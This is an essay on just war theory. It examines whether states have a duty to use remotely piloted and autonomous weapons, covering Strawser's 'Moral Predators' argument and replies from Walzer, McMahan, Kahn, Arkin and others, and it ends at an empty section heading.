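# Arguments that just war theory requires using unmanned and autonomous weapons

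## What just war theory said about soldiers' risk before 2010

Just war theory concerns when a state may go to war and how its soldiers may fight. It differs both from pacifism, which holds that no war is permissible, and from the kind of realism that holds that morality stops applying once war begins. Most of its rules are restrictions, but in 2010 the American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that a state fighting a just war also has a duty to use unmanned aircraft where it can, because they keep its pilots out of danger. Other philosophers have since extended his reasoning to weapons that pick their own targets, which states have discussed restricting in treaty talks in Geneva. Both arguments depend on older views about how much danger soldiers ought to accept, and for whose sake.

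Unmanned weapons differ in who decides to fire. With a remotely piloted aircraft (commonly called a drone), a person elsewhere decides. The crew of the Royal Air Force's Reaper, for example, sat in a ground station, watched the target on a screen and released the missile themselves. An autonomous weapon, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Israel's Harpy, a small explosive aircraft for destroying air-defence radars, circles over an area after launch and dives on a radar when it picks up the signal, without anyone approving that strike. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, distinguishes unmanned weapons by the operator's place in the decision "loop". An operator in the loop fires the weapon, and one on the loop watches and can override it. A weapon with nobody in either position is out of the loop, though a person has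 still set its mission beforehand. Leveringhaus also admits that the boundary between autonomous and merely automated weapons is fluid. The Harpy is close to that boundary because it responds only to radar.

### The rules, and the problem of side effects

Just war theorists divide their rules in two. *Jus ad bellum* covers the decision to go to war. Seth Lazar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, lists six usual conditions: a just cause, a legitimate authority, a right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality (the good the war does must outweigh the harm) and last resort. *Jus in bello* covers conduct within the war. Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, requires soldiers to attack only legitimate targets. Proportionality here requires that the harm they expect to do to civilians not be excessive relative to the military gain. Necessity requires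 them to use the least harmful means feasible.

Necessity is where the choice of weapon comes in. To judge whether an attack is proportionate, on Lazar's account, one compares its harm with what would happen if nobody acted against the threat. To judge whether it is necessary, one compares it with every other option that has some prospect of working. An attack that kills more civilians than the alternative may still count as necessary if the alternative would cost soldiers' lives, and so somebody has to say how many soldiers' lives, or how much risk to them, is enough. (Safer soldiers cannot help to justify the war itself, Lazar adds, since the danger to them arises only if the state decides to fight.)

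To judge attacks that kill civilians unintentionally, just war theorists took the doctrine of double effect from Catholic moral theology. It permits an act that foreseeably causes harm if the person does not intend the harm, either as a goal or as a means to it, and the harm is not out of proportion to the good. A pilot may therefore bomb a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill a few people who live beside it, if the factory matters enough to the war. The pilot may not bomb a row of houses to frighten the enemy government into surrender, even if that kills no more people and ends the war sooner. Leveringhaus, who uses much the same pair of cases, suggests telling them apart by imagining that the civilians are not there. Bombing the factory would still achieve what the pilot wanted, but bombing the houses would not.

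Michael Walzer, the American political philosopher whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) began the modern debate, thought the doctrine of double effect asked too little of soldiers. A bomber crew can truthfully say that it did not intend the civilian deaths near its target, even if it did nothing to avoid them. Walzer therefore added a requirement of "due care". Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, separates two parts of it: soldiers must try to reduce the number of civilians they kill, and they must accept greater risk to themselves if necessary to do so. Walzer held that this risk has a limit but gave no formula for finding it. He and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit later gave the example of soldiers who come under fire from a rooftop. The soldiers should try to get close enough to learn who is inside, or to aim at the men on the roof, rather than pull back and call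 in artillery to destroy the building.

The most obvious reason for soldiers to accept danger is that those who go closer see better and hit fewer of the wrong people. But Walzer also treated the acceptance of risk as the best evidence that soldiers mean what they say about sparing civilians, and Olsthoorn suspects that Walzer cared more about this sign of commitment than about whether the effort succeeds. Which reason is right makes little practical difference as long as soldiers can protect civilians only by endangering themselves, but it matters a good deal once a weapon can see as well as a soldier at close range while its operator sits somewhere safe.

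### Whose safety comes first

Western armies were moving away from Walzer's demand. The sociologist Martin Shaw used the term "risk transfer" for their practice of making their own soldiers safer by exposing civilians to more danger. The usual example is NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999. The deaths of eighteen American soldiers in Somalia had damaged the Clinton administration, and the philosopher Jeff McMahan recounts in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* (2010) that it then gave almost absolute priority to avoiding any more. NATO sent no ground troops, and its pilots flew above the reach of Serbian anti-aircraft fire. No pilots died. Olsthoorn puts the number of civilian deaths at about 500, and the victims included ethnic Albanians whom NATO had come to protect.

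We can only guess how many of the 500 would have lived if the pilots had flown lower, although McMahan has no doubt that NATO's tactics raised the toll. The tactics did not clearly break the law, either. Sloane, in *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, points out that the committee that reviewed the bombing for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought military leaders could reasonably disagree about whether it was proportionate. The treaty standard forbids harm that is "excessive" relative to the military advantage, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

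In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), Asa Kasher, a philosopher who advised the Israeli army's College of National Defense, and Amos Yadlin, a major general who had commanded the college, defended protecting soldiers on principle. They ranked the state's duties to spare life, putting its own civilians first, then foreign bystanders in territory it effectively controls, then its own soldiers, and last foreign bystanders in territory it does not control. They gave two reasons for ranking soldiers above the last group. The first is that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, whose life is as precious as anyone's, and the state needs a compelling reason to endanger it. The second is that a state is responsible for the safety of the people under its control, so if militants hide among civilians elsewhere, it has no duty to risk its troops to protect those civilians.

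McMahan calls the argument from the soldier's worth a non sequitur, and he is surely right. Nobody had claimed that soldiers' lives are worth less, and equal worth is a reason to count their lives equally, not to put them first. He answers the argument from control with an analogy. A mother sends her son on a dangerous errand and, because she has a special duty to protect him, tells him to look after himself even if bystanders get hurt. Her duty doesn't permit him to do anything that would be wrong if he were an orphan. Likewise, a state's duty to its soldiers cannot permit them to treat foreign civilians in ways that would otherwise be wrong.

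The dispute became public after Israel's invasion of Gaza in 2008–2009, in which more than a thousand Palestinians and ten Israeli soldiers died. Margalit and Walzer answered Kasher and Yadlin in May 2009 with a thought experiment, which Sloane describes. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, captures the Israeli kibbutz of Manara and shelters among the people there, and Israel has to retake it. In one version the people are Israelis, and in others they are friendly foreign volunteers, foreign protesters hostile to Israel's policies, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in by force. Margalit and Walzer held that Israel may not accept more harm to the people in the other versions than it would accept to its own citizens.

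Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books that June, denying that they put "our" soldiers before "their" civilians. They wrote that Israel had made more than 150,000 warning calls to people living near militants in Gaza, and that the "costs" Walzer asks soldiers to accept need not include danger to their lives. Their denial is hard to reconcile with their own ranking, which puts soldiers first wherever the state lacks effective control. Margalit and Walzer observed that an army never controls the ground it is attacking, since it would then have no need to attack, so the exception covers nearly every battlefield. The United States had tried warnings in Vietnam before declaring "free fire zones", and the old, the sick and their carers had stayed behind.

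The Israeli political scientist Shlomo Avineri found the supposed equivalence between one's own civilians and the enemy's preposterous: no elected government would endanger its troops for both alike. Margalit and Walzer gave some ground here. A state must protect its own civilians against every attack from any quarter, and it owes foreigners nothing of the kind. Nationality drops out only when the state is itself attacking and imposing the risk. That seems enough to meet Avineri, and it goes some way towards meeting Sloane, who defends a measure of partiality with an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. A father may save his daughter rather than several strangers. But he may not kill the strangers to save her, and a bombing raid is a good deal more like killing than like failing to rescue. (Sloane replies that lawful attacks in war are not crimes, and that some partiality survives even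 there.)

Sloane objects more convincingly that, under the Manara rule, a government that is careless with its own people's lives, such as North Korea's, could be equally careless with the lives of foreigners. The rule evidently needs a separate limit on civilian harm. This is a flaw in the rule as a measure of proportionality, but it doesn't support putting soldiers first.

McMahan accepts Margalit and Walzer's main conclusion but rejects most of their reasons. They based the soldier's duty to take risks on training and the capacity to injure, whereas McMahan bases it on the soldier's job, as with police officers, firefighters and lifeguards. If the only ways to stop a gang from beating someone are to use a method that slightly injures the victim or to get hurt oneself, a passer-by may choose the method that injures the victim, but a police officer may not.

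McMahan also thinks soldiers owe more to some civilians than to others. In one example, a government holds a hundred innocent people and means to kill fifty of them at random. A rescue that kills five of the hundred as a side effect raises each captive's chance of survival from 50 to 95 per cent. McMahan argues that the rescuers should prefer it to a plan that kills five uninvolved neutrals, because only the captives stand to gain from the risk. On this view, Kosovo was in one respect easier to justify than Gaza, since many of NATO's victims belonged to the population it was defending.

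### Who is liable to attack

So far the soldiers' own claim to safety has gone unexamined. To be liable to attack is to have lost one's right against it, so that the attacker does one no wrong. On the traditional view, which Walzer defended, soldiers lose that right simply by fighting, because they pose a threat to others. It makes no difference whether their cause is just. Combatants on both sides may attack each other, and each does wrong only by breaking the rules of conduct. (The legal scholar Paul Kahn would later ask what becomes of this licence when one side runs no risk at all.)

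McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, used one of Walzer's own examples to challenge his view that an aggressor's soldiers may shoot the people who resist them. Walzer agrees that a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun cannot plead self-defence, since the robber had no right to be robbing the bank. He argued that soldiers are different because their states coerce and deceive them, so they are not responsible for the war. McMahan replied that coercion and deception are excuses, which may free soldiers from blame without making it permissible for them to kill.

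McMahan and his allies, known as revisionists, hold instead that people become liable to attack through responsibility for a *wrongful* threat. Just combatants threaten their enemies, but not wrongfully, so they keep their right not to be attacked unless they fight by unjust means. A Mises Institute review of McMahan's book *Killing in War* (2009) quotes his exception for soldiers who pursue a just cause by killing innocent people on purpose, as the Allies did when they bombed German and Japanese cities. A just combatant in Strawser's sense thus needs both a justified cause and justified means.

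The revisionist account leads to what Lazar calls the responsibility dilemma. Taxpayers and voters also contribute to unjust wars. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable to attack, many civilians are legitimate targets. If it takes a lot, many soldiers on the unjust side are not legitimate targets, and hardly any war can be fought permissibly. McMahan accepts that some civilians may be liable to some harms, but he would keep an absolute legal ban on attacking civilians, because nearly all soldiers believe their side is in the right. Lazar (2017) still judges, in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, that the revisionists have radically undermined Walzer's defence of his principles.

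Walzer holds that an enemy who kills a just combatant within the rules does him no wrong. McMahan thinks the killing is a wrong, which gives a state that can prevent it more reason to do so. Margalit and Walzer feared that McMahan's view would lead back to Kasher and Yadlin's position, because soldiers and civilians on the just side would be equally innocent and one could hardly ask the soldiers to bear more risk. McMahan replies that innocent people can still have jobs that require them to take risks, as lifeguards do.

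### Permissions and duties

Most of these principles settle what soldiers are permitted to do. A state that is merely permitted to use remotely piloted aircraft does nothing wrong by sending a pilot instead, but if it has a duty to use them, it owes somebody a justification for sending the pilot.

Duties also differ in strength. An absolute duty holds whatever the consequences, while a *pro tanto* duty holds unless weightier reasons oppose it. For example, the need to help an injured stranger outweighs a promise to meet a friend for lunch. Walzer's duty of due care is *pro tanto*, since soldiers need not accept every risk. Even his ban on attacking civilians is not absolute, because he allowed an exception for a "supreme emergency" on the scale of a Nazi victory.

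Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) already required attackers to take all feasible precautions, in their choice of weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. Whether commanders owe a similar duty to their own soldiers, and whether it could require keeping them out of the cockpit altogether, is a separate question. Kasher and Yadlin came closest to addressing it when they insisted that the state owes a conscript a justification for putting his life at risk. But they were writing about cases in which protecting the conscript put civilians in more danger, and Margalit and Walzer objected to that added danger.

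## Strawser's 2010 argument for a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft

Strawser began with a simpler case, in which keeping a pilot out of danger doesn't increase the danger to anyone else. He was an Air Force veteran working on a doctorate at the University of Connecticut, and he said in UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones* that he had come to the subject "ethically suspicious of drones". He nevertheless concluded that states are sometimes obliged to use them in "Moral Predators", a 2010 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics* whose title refers to the American Predator drone.

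### The principle of unnecessary risk

The argument depends on what Strawser calls the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn quotes in full. It applies when one person orders another to accomplish a good goal. Other things being equal, the person giving the order must choose a means that does not violate the demands of justice and does not make the world worse. Nor may the means expose the other person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in some way that safer means cannot. Applied to aircraft, the argument runs as follows:

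1. Commanders who order people to pursue a good goal must not, other things being equal, expose them to potentially lethal risk that does nothing for the goal.
2. A pilot who flies an aircraft remotely avoids the lethal risk that a pilot aboard would run.
3. Flying remotely does not reduce the pilot's ability to act justly, which includes obeying the rules of discrimination and proportionality.
4. Commanders pursuing a good goal therefore have a duty, other things being equal, to use remotely piloted aircraft instead of sending pilots.

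The philosopher Ryan Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, compares the commander to a police department that owns a bomb-disposal robot. It would be wrong for the department to send an officer to defuse a bomb by hand, and Jenkins thinks the principle behind this judgment is uncontroversial. He is more cautious than Strawser in applying it to drones. He argues that they *usually* reduce the risk to soldiers and *usually* sacrifice nothing of greater value, so using them is *sometimes* obligatory.

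Jenkins also words the principle better, requiring commanders to minimise the risk to soldiers unless doing so would sacrifice some *greater* value. During the Second World War the Japanese navy used manned torpedoes called Kaitens, whose pilots had no chance of surviving. Olsthoorn notes that the navy sacrificed them for a rather minimal gain in accuracy. Suppose a country with a just cause did the same. Strawser's clause about lethal risk would not rule this out, because the pilot's death would help to achieve the goal, if only slightly, in a way that safer means could not. Jenkins's wording would rule it out, because a little accuracy is not worth more than the pilot's life. Strawser could perhaps exclude the torpedo as a violation of justice, but it seems simpler to weigh the risk against what it achieves.

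### One mission, flown two ways

Strawser's own examples of justified use are Poland using drones against Germany's invasion, had it owned them, and Kuwait using them against Iraq's. Suppose that a country in their position has to destroy a bridge that the invader uses to bring up ammunition. It can send a piloted jet or a drone with the same missile. To invent some figures, either has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the bridge and would kill two civilians on average. The pilot has a 2 per cent chance of dying in the jet and none in the drone's ground station. Putting the pilot in the jet achieves nothing that would justify the 2 per cent risk, so the commander must send the drone.

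If the drone's camera were worse, its crew could not tell ammunition lorries from buses full of refugees, and the expected number of civilian deaths would rise from two to six. A pilot flying over the bridge would see the buses, so the danger to the pilot would serve a purpose and the duty to send the drone would lapse. Strawser's principle does not require the commander to send the jet instead. Whether the commander must do so depends on how much risk soldiers should accept for civilians, which Walzer addresses with his idea of due care, though a 2 per cent risk to one pilot seems a small risk to take to save four lives.

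In another version of the case, the camera works, but the commander belongs to the invading army and the bridge carries the defenders' ammunition. The principle does not apply because the goal is no longer good. Even if the commander is going to attack anyway, he does not owe the pilot the safer aircraft, because calling off the attack would be safer still.

Enemy air defences also weaken Strawser's historical examples. The legal scholar Joshua Andresen, in *Putting Lethal Force on the Table*, notes that the Predator and the larger Reaper have top speeds of only 135 and 200 miles per hour, and that even an air force of Second World War standard could shoot them down. The Luftwaffe would easily have shot down Polish Predators. If a drone can't reach the bridge it is meant to destroy, the risk to a pilot becomes necessary again. Where a Predator can survive, a fast jet at high altitude is usually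 fairly safe too, so using a drone avoids much more risk when the alternative is a low-flying aircraft or a raid by soldiers on the ground.

Cheap drones have changed this calculation but have not settled it. Ukraine has used commercial models that cost a few hundred dollars each, so it can afford to lose them. But their pilots often work close to the front, and Rebera and Wood (2025) observe in *Virtues and Rules in War* that pilots there are in almost constant danger of being killed. Some American crews in Afghanistan flew from forward bases within range of mortars. How much remote piloting reduces a pilot's risk depends on where the pilot is.

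### What Strawser does not defend

Strawser limited his claim to weapons that a person fires or supervises, according to The Other Side of History's *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), a blog post that goes through the article's six objections in order. The objection that prompts this limit is that drones will lead to autonomous weapons, which would be impermissible. Strawser replies that nobody has shown that one must lead to the other, and he recommends that Western states go on developing drones while banning the development of autonomous weapons. In the interview with UConn Today he gave a reason: "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible." (He returned to the subject in a 2015 paper with Duncan Purves and Jenkins.)

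Strawser did not defend everything the United States was doing with its drones. He told UConn Today that the CIA's killing of suspected threats raised problems of national sovereignty and due process. In his 2010 article, he treats such killings as a fault of policy and blames the people who order them, not the aircraft.

Strawser answers the worry that crews cannot see well enough to distinguish combatants from civilians by saying that drones fly lower than manned aircraft and have good cameras. Another worry is the strain on people who kill from a desk and then drive home to a child's soccer match. Strawser replies that pilots in no danger are less tempted to break the rules and have more time to check the target, and that officers and lawyers can watch the recordings. If the contrast with home life is too stressful, he says, the air force can move pilots nearer the war. Moving them would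 give up some of the safety that drones are meant to provide.

Strawser's reply to people who live under the drones and regard them as a coward's weapon is "So be it", but he concedes that states should not use drones if studies showed that they made it harder to win over the local population. The Other Side of History says he should have stopped at "So be it". That would have been inconsistent with his own argument, because if drones lose the support that a just war needs, they are a worse means to its goal, and the pilot's risk may be worth taking. A commander of the Pakistani Taliban, whom Olsthoorn cites, claimed that each strike brought him three or four suicide bombers. He had good reason to exaggerate, but Strawser agrees that an effect of this kind could defeat the duty to use drones.

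### Killing without risk

The Yale law professor Paul Kahn had published a more fundamental objection in 2002, in "The Paradox of Riskless Warfare". Like Walzer, Kahn regards the soldiers on both sides as morally innocent. He argues that they may kill each other because each side puts the other at risk and each soldier may act in self-defence, whatever the aims of the war. A soldier whom the enemy cannot reach has nothing to defend himself against, and so may not kill. Every army tries to remove the risk to its own side, but on Kahn's view an army that fully succeeded would lose its right to fight.

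Strawser denies that the right to kill comes from mutual risk. He accepts McMahan's view that only combatants on the unjust side are liable to attack. A just combatant therefore has no chivalric reason to "fight fair" and does not owe the enemy a chance to hit back. Jenkins adds that armies have long killed from a distance with cannon, artillery and cruise missiles. An essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2016) quotes M. Shane Riza, who calls the ambition to kill from a distance "the oldest dream of the second-oldest profession". Precedent alone does not answer Kahn's objection, however, because he could condemn a riskless war fought with cruise missiles for the same reason.

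Galliott (2012), in *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection*, replied that Strawser had dismissed the moral equality of combatants too easily. Galliott argued that if the asymmetry becomes great enough, a state may lose its justification for going to war and have only some form of policing left to it. The people on the other side would then have much more protection, since police are normally supposed to arrest suspects rather than kill them. But this would give no reason to endanger the operator, since the bomb-disposal robot itself belongs to a police department. If Galliott is right, the state is allowed to use less force, but Strawser's principle still applies to whatever force is allowed.

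In his *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* (2012), written for a collection that Strawser edited, McMahan attacks Kahn's account of why killing in war is permissible. He allows that drone operators whose own country is under attack can perhaps still claim self-defence, since they are under some sort of threat as citizens. But soldiers who intervene to stop atrocities abroad are under no threat until they join in, so on Kahn's view they could not fire the first shot with *any* weapon. They would have to wait for the killers to attack them, and the killers could continue the massacre by ignoring the soldiers.

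Kahn allows intervention only where the parties are already using force against each other symmetrically. McMahan points out that this rules out rescuing a population that cannot fight back, which is when rescue is most urgent, and concludes that a theory with this result cannot be the correct account of the morality of war. This seems right. Someone who may kill to defend others need not be in danger personally, so the paradox disappears once Kahn allows defence of others.

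Walzer came close to Kahn's position in a 1999 essay on Kosovo, writing that "You can't kill unless you are prepared to die." McMahan finds the passage obscure. If Walzer meant only that soldiers may not protect themselves by shifting risk onto civilians, McMahan largely agrees, but that principle gives no reason to object to a drone that shifts no risk. Olsthoorn makes a related point about pilots who fly low to show that they are willing to take risks. If a drone would endanger the people below less, the pilots are exposing civilians to harm to prove their own valour.

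### More strikes, and more deaths

The other serious objection is that governments use force more readily when their weapons keep soldiers safe, because the prospect of dead soldiers has often held them back. Strawser answers that any technical advantage has the same effect, since it makes success more likely. Jenkins goes further and says that a lower threshold for using force may be welcome. If the United States had been able to act in Rwanda in 1994 without risking soldiers, it might have helped to prevent a genocide. He says that whether the lower threshold does harm should be judged case by case, and that any such harm is not an objection to drone strikes in themselves.

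That reply works if governments mostly use their new freedom well. Walzer was less confident that they would, and he regarded the ease of killing by drone as itself a temptation. The hope of using drones for humanitarian rescue is also weaker than it looks, because Predators and Reapers cannot withstand a capable air defence. Andresen argues that they could not have carried out NATO's air campaign over Kosovo because they are too vulnerable and have too little firepower.

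Andresen also objects to the comparison that defences of drones usually depend on. In his introduction to *Killing by Remote Control*, Strawser wrote that "other kinds of weapon platforms or even soldiers on the ground" could carry out the same targeted killings. Andresen calls this the "interchangeability thesis" and thinks it is false. A Tomahawk cruise missile typically has a 1,000-pound warhead and a blast radius of several hundred feet, while the Hellfire missile that drones usually carry has a 20-pound warhead and a blast radius of about 50 feet. Firing Tomahawks into villages would almost certainly be unlawful and would be hard to deny afterwards. Between 2009 and 2016 the Obama administration carried out more than 450 drone strikes outside areas of active hostilities, and Andresen finds it unimaginable that it could have carried out as many secret commando raids or cruise missile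 strikes instead. Many of the strikes would therefore not have happened without drones.

The dispute is about the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the weapon, and much depends on it. For example, a hypothetical state carries out ten strikes a year with manned aircraft. Once it has drones, it uses them for those ten and, because they are safe and discreet, for forty more that it would never have attempted with pilots.

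| Invented example | Strikes | Civilian deaths per strike | Total civilian deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manned aircraft only | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Drones replacing those strikes | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Additional drone strikes | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| All drone strikes | 50 | 2 | 100 |

In this example, a strike by a manned aircraft kills 6 civilians and a drone strike kills 2. Replacing the 10 manned strikes with drone strikes saves 40 lives a year, but 40 additional drone strikes kill 80 civilians, so the yearly total rises from 60 to 100. Drones kill more civilians overall if the number of strikes grows by a larger factor than the deaths per strike fall (in this case, if it more than triples).

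The additional strikes could still be justified despite the higher total, since they might prevent attacks that would kill more than eighty people. But the state has to justify them by comparison with doing nothing. The six people a jet would have killed each time are irrelevant, because the state would not have sent the jet.

Strawser can reply that his principle assumes a justified mission and concerns how to fly it. That reply is enough for a commander who has a bridge to destroy, but a government deciding whether to build a fleet of drones faces a different question, because the fleet will affect which missions it orders for years to come. Strawser's principle also forbids means that make the world worse. If a government can foresee that it will misuse the fleet, that harm counts against the duty, even if every pilot is safer. The threshold objection therefore does not undermine the duty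 to use drones in a single justified mission, but it makes a duty to acquire them much harder to derive.

Andresen proposes changing the rules on where such strikes may take place. Away from active fighting, he would have lawyers examine the whole area that a missile would destroy. If that area is substantially civilian, such as a market or a block of flats, the state could not attack it, even if an enemy fighter were inside. He would also count long-term effects, such as new recruits for the enemy, when judging proportionality. These rules would stop many of the additional strikes without putting pilots back in danger.

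McMahan agrees with Strawser that the operator's safety is an unambiguous good when the operator is a just combatant, but he adds that nobody can reserve the weapons for people with a just cause. Fear of losing soldiers deters aggressors as well as rescuers, and McMahan thinks that safe weapons may weaken that deterrent. He concludes that we have to weigh the safety of just combatants against the danger of making war safer for unjust ones. The answer depends partly on facts, and a state that refuses to use drones may do little to keep them from others. Its refusal would help only if it led others to refuse too, for instance through a treaty.

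### A duty in law

The legal scholar Oren Gross has argued that the law of armed conflict also implies a duty to use drones. The most direct basis is the duty to take feasible precautions for civilians in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol. If a commander has both a drone and a jet that could destroy the target, and the drone would kill fewer civilians, then using the drone is a feasible precaution and the commander must take it.

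Under Strawser's principle, the commander owes it to the pilot to use the drone, and this could hold even if the drone made no difference to civilians. Under Article 57, the commander owes the duty to the civilians, and would have to use the drone even if the pilot were equally safe in the jet. The legal duty also binds both sides, because the law of armed conflict applies whether or not a side's cause is just. The invading commander at the bridge, to whom Strawser's principle does not apply, would still have to choose the drone if it spared civilians.

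The duty in Article 57 is also narrower because it governs the choice of weapon for an attack that someone is already planning. A state could therefore obey it in all fifty strikes of the invented example and still kill forty more civilians than before.

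## The argument extended to autonomous weapons, 2009 to 2022

Strawser left autonomous weapons out of his argument, but a case for them already existed, based more on the safety of civilians than on that of soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in a 2009 book, and again in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), that machines could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A machine does not have to fire to protect itself, so it can wait until it has identified the target. It feels no rage or fear, can carry sensors that see through walls, and can quickly combine information from many sources. It also need not share people's tendency under stress to ignore whatever contradicts their expectations, which may be one reason the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

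Arkin relied on a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's office about troops in Iraq for his evidence of how human soldiers behave. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Seventeen per cent thought they should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines would not commit to reporting a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Angry troops were about twice as likely as calm ones to behave unethically.

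These figures are bad, but Arkin had no similar figures for machines to compare them with. He had only a prototype that his laboratory had tested in simulation, and he called the work very preliminary. The survey also does not show how many civilians died because soldiers were angry, though Nathan Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots* (2020), cites the same report as finding that 4 per cent of soldiers and 7 per cent of marines had physically harmed civilians without need. Calm crews also kill civilians when they misread a screen, and a machine would avoid those deaths only if it recognised targets better than people do.

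Emotions can also make soldiers reluctant to fire. Arkin cites US Army interviews with 400 men from the Second World War, of whom only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have disputed the 15 per cent figure, but a machine would lack whatever reluctance to kill soldiers do have.

Arkin's argument is consequentialist. It judges the weapons by their results, so states should develop them if they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin wrote that there may be a "moral imperative" to use such weapons if they outperform soldiers. He compared this to the imperative that Human Rights Watch had recognised to use precision-guided bombs in cities. He nevertheless supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards, and expected them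 to work only in narrow situations, alongside soldiers. Like the duty in Article 57, Arkin's imperative is meant to benefit civilians.

### What sensors cannot detect

McMahan doubted that better sensors would solve the problem of discrimination. If a machine recognises combatants by certain markers, they can remove them. This is risky against human troops, who may give up trying to tell fighters from civilians and shoot at everyone. But a machine programmed to spare apparent civilians would stop firing. Its owners would have to reprogram it, which would remove the discrimination that was the reason for using it. Programming it to attack anyone with a gun would not help in a country like the United States, where many civilians carry guns.

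This objection is strong where the enemy fights on foot, but a submarine can't be mistaken for a civilian. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons but grants that they may reliably distinguish military from civilian targets under water, in air combat, and against artillery or air defences. Even in these settings, he argues, a warship that needs its whole crew to keep it afloat is no longer a legitimate target, yet may look the same on radar as one that can fight.

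McMahan's other objection is that no sensor can detect moral liability to attack, which on his view depends partly on whose cause is just. But soldiers cannot observe liability either, so this hardly shows that machines would choose worse targets in a war that is already just. Unlike a machine, though, a soldier can decide that the war is unjust and refuse to fight. McMahan fears that, with enough preprogrammed weapons, a few leaders could wage an unjust war without convincing any soldiers that it was just. As with drones, this is a stronger objection to building the weapons than to using them in a justified attack.

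### The risk to each civilian

Many just war theorists would reject Arkin's way of adding up lives because it seems to allow a state to sacrifice some innocent people whenever doing so saves more. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons by asking instead whether each person the weapons put at risk could reasonably accept that risk.

Suppose that country B is at war with country A. Simpson and Müller use r1 for the risk of unjust death that A's civilians face from an all-human force, and r2 for the risk that the same civilians face from a force with autonomous weapons. B may use the weapons only if they meet two conditions:

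1. r2 is lower than r1.
2. r2 is as low as is technologically feasible.

Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show why fairness does not demand more. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 40. Policies E and F are Lenman's, and Simpson and Müller add G and H.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
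|---|---|---:|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | No risk for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

Policy F saves nine more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would be with no policy. They can fairly complain that other people's safety does not justify this. Nobody can make that complaint about G, which removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest. The less fortunate half is as safe under G as under E. Policy H, like G, results in ten deaths, but it shares the risk equally, so Simpson and Müller would require it wherever it was available. Autonomous weapons cannot produce anything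 like H, because they remove all danger to B's soldiers but leave some for A's civilians.

Simpson and Müller compare the weapons to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger to the villagers, but they still benefit if they are less likely to drown than before. The weapons therefore need not be perfect. One that attacked a civilian for every hundred combatants could be permissible if it met both conditions. But they reject the priority that Kasher and Yadlin gave to a state's own soldiers, so B may not accept a rise in r2 to protect its troops.

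The comparison with the dam is not quite fair, because B's own army causes r1, whereas nobody causes the floods. Sparrow makes this kind of objection to the claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to attacks by the Pakistani army. He thinks their consent was in many ways coerced, because they had to choose between two threats and were responsible for neither. If B's war is unjust, the objection seems right, and B deserves no credit for killing fewer people than it might have. But if the war is just and the attack proportionate, B was entitled to impose r1, and A's civilians gain when it imposes less.

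### From permission to requirement

Simpson and Müller call something "obligatory" only when they discuss how safe the weapons must be. In their view, engineers must build a weapon that never attacks the wrong target if they can, and otherwise the best they can do is good enough. These two conditions are necessary for using the weapons justly but not sufficient, since the weapons might, for example, make governments too willing to go to war.

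Their reasoning nevertheless supports a *pro tanto* duty to use the weapons, and not only a permission. It relies on Lenman's principle that anyone who imposes a risk must take all reasonable precautions for the safety of each person affected. Suppose that B is going to carry out a justified attack anyway and already owns a weapon that meets both conditions. If it sends soldiers instead, it exposes A's civilians to r1 when it could have exposed them to the smaller r2. Unless B has a good reason to send the soldiers, it then fails to take a reasonable precaution.

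But B may have a third option. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack by soldiers gives each civilian near the target a 6 in 1,000 chance of dying, an autonomous weapon a 4 in 1,000 chance, and a remotely piloted aircraft a 3 in 1,000 chance. The autonomous weapon is safer than the soldiers, but B owes it to the civilians to take the further precaution of sending the remotely piloted aircraft. A duty to use autonomous weapons for civilians' sake would require them to outperform every feasible alternative, and soldiers on the ground may be the easiest alternative to outperform.

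### Sparing the operator

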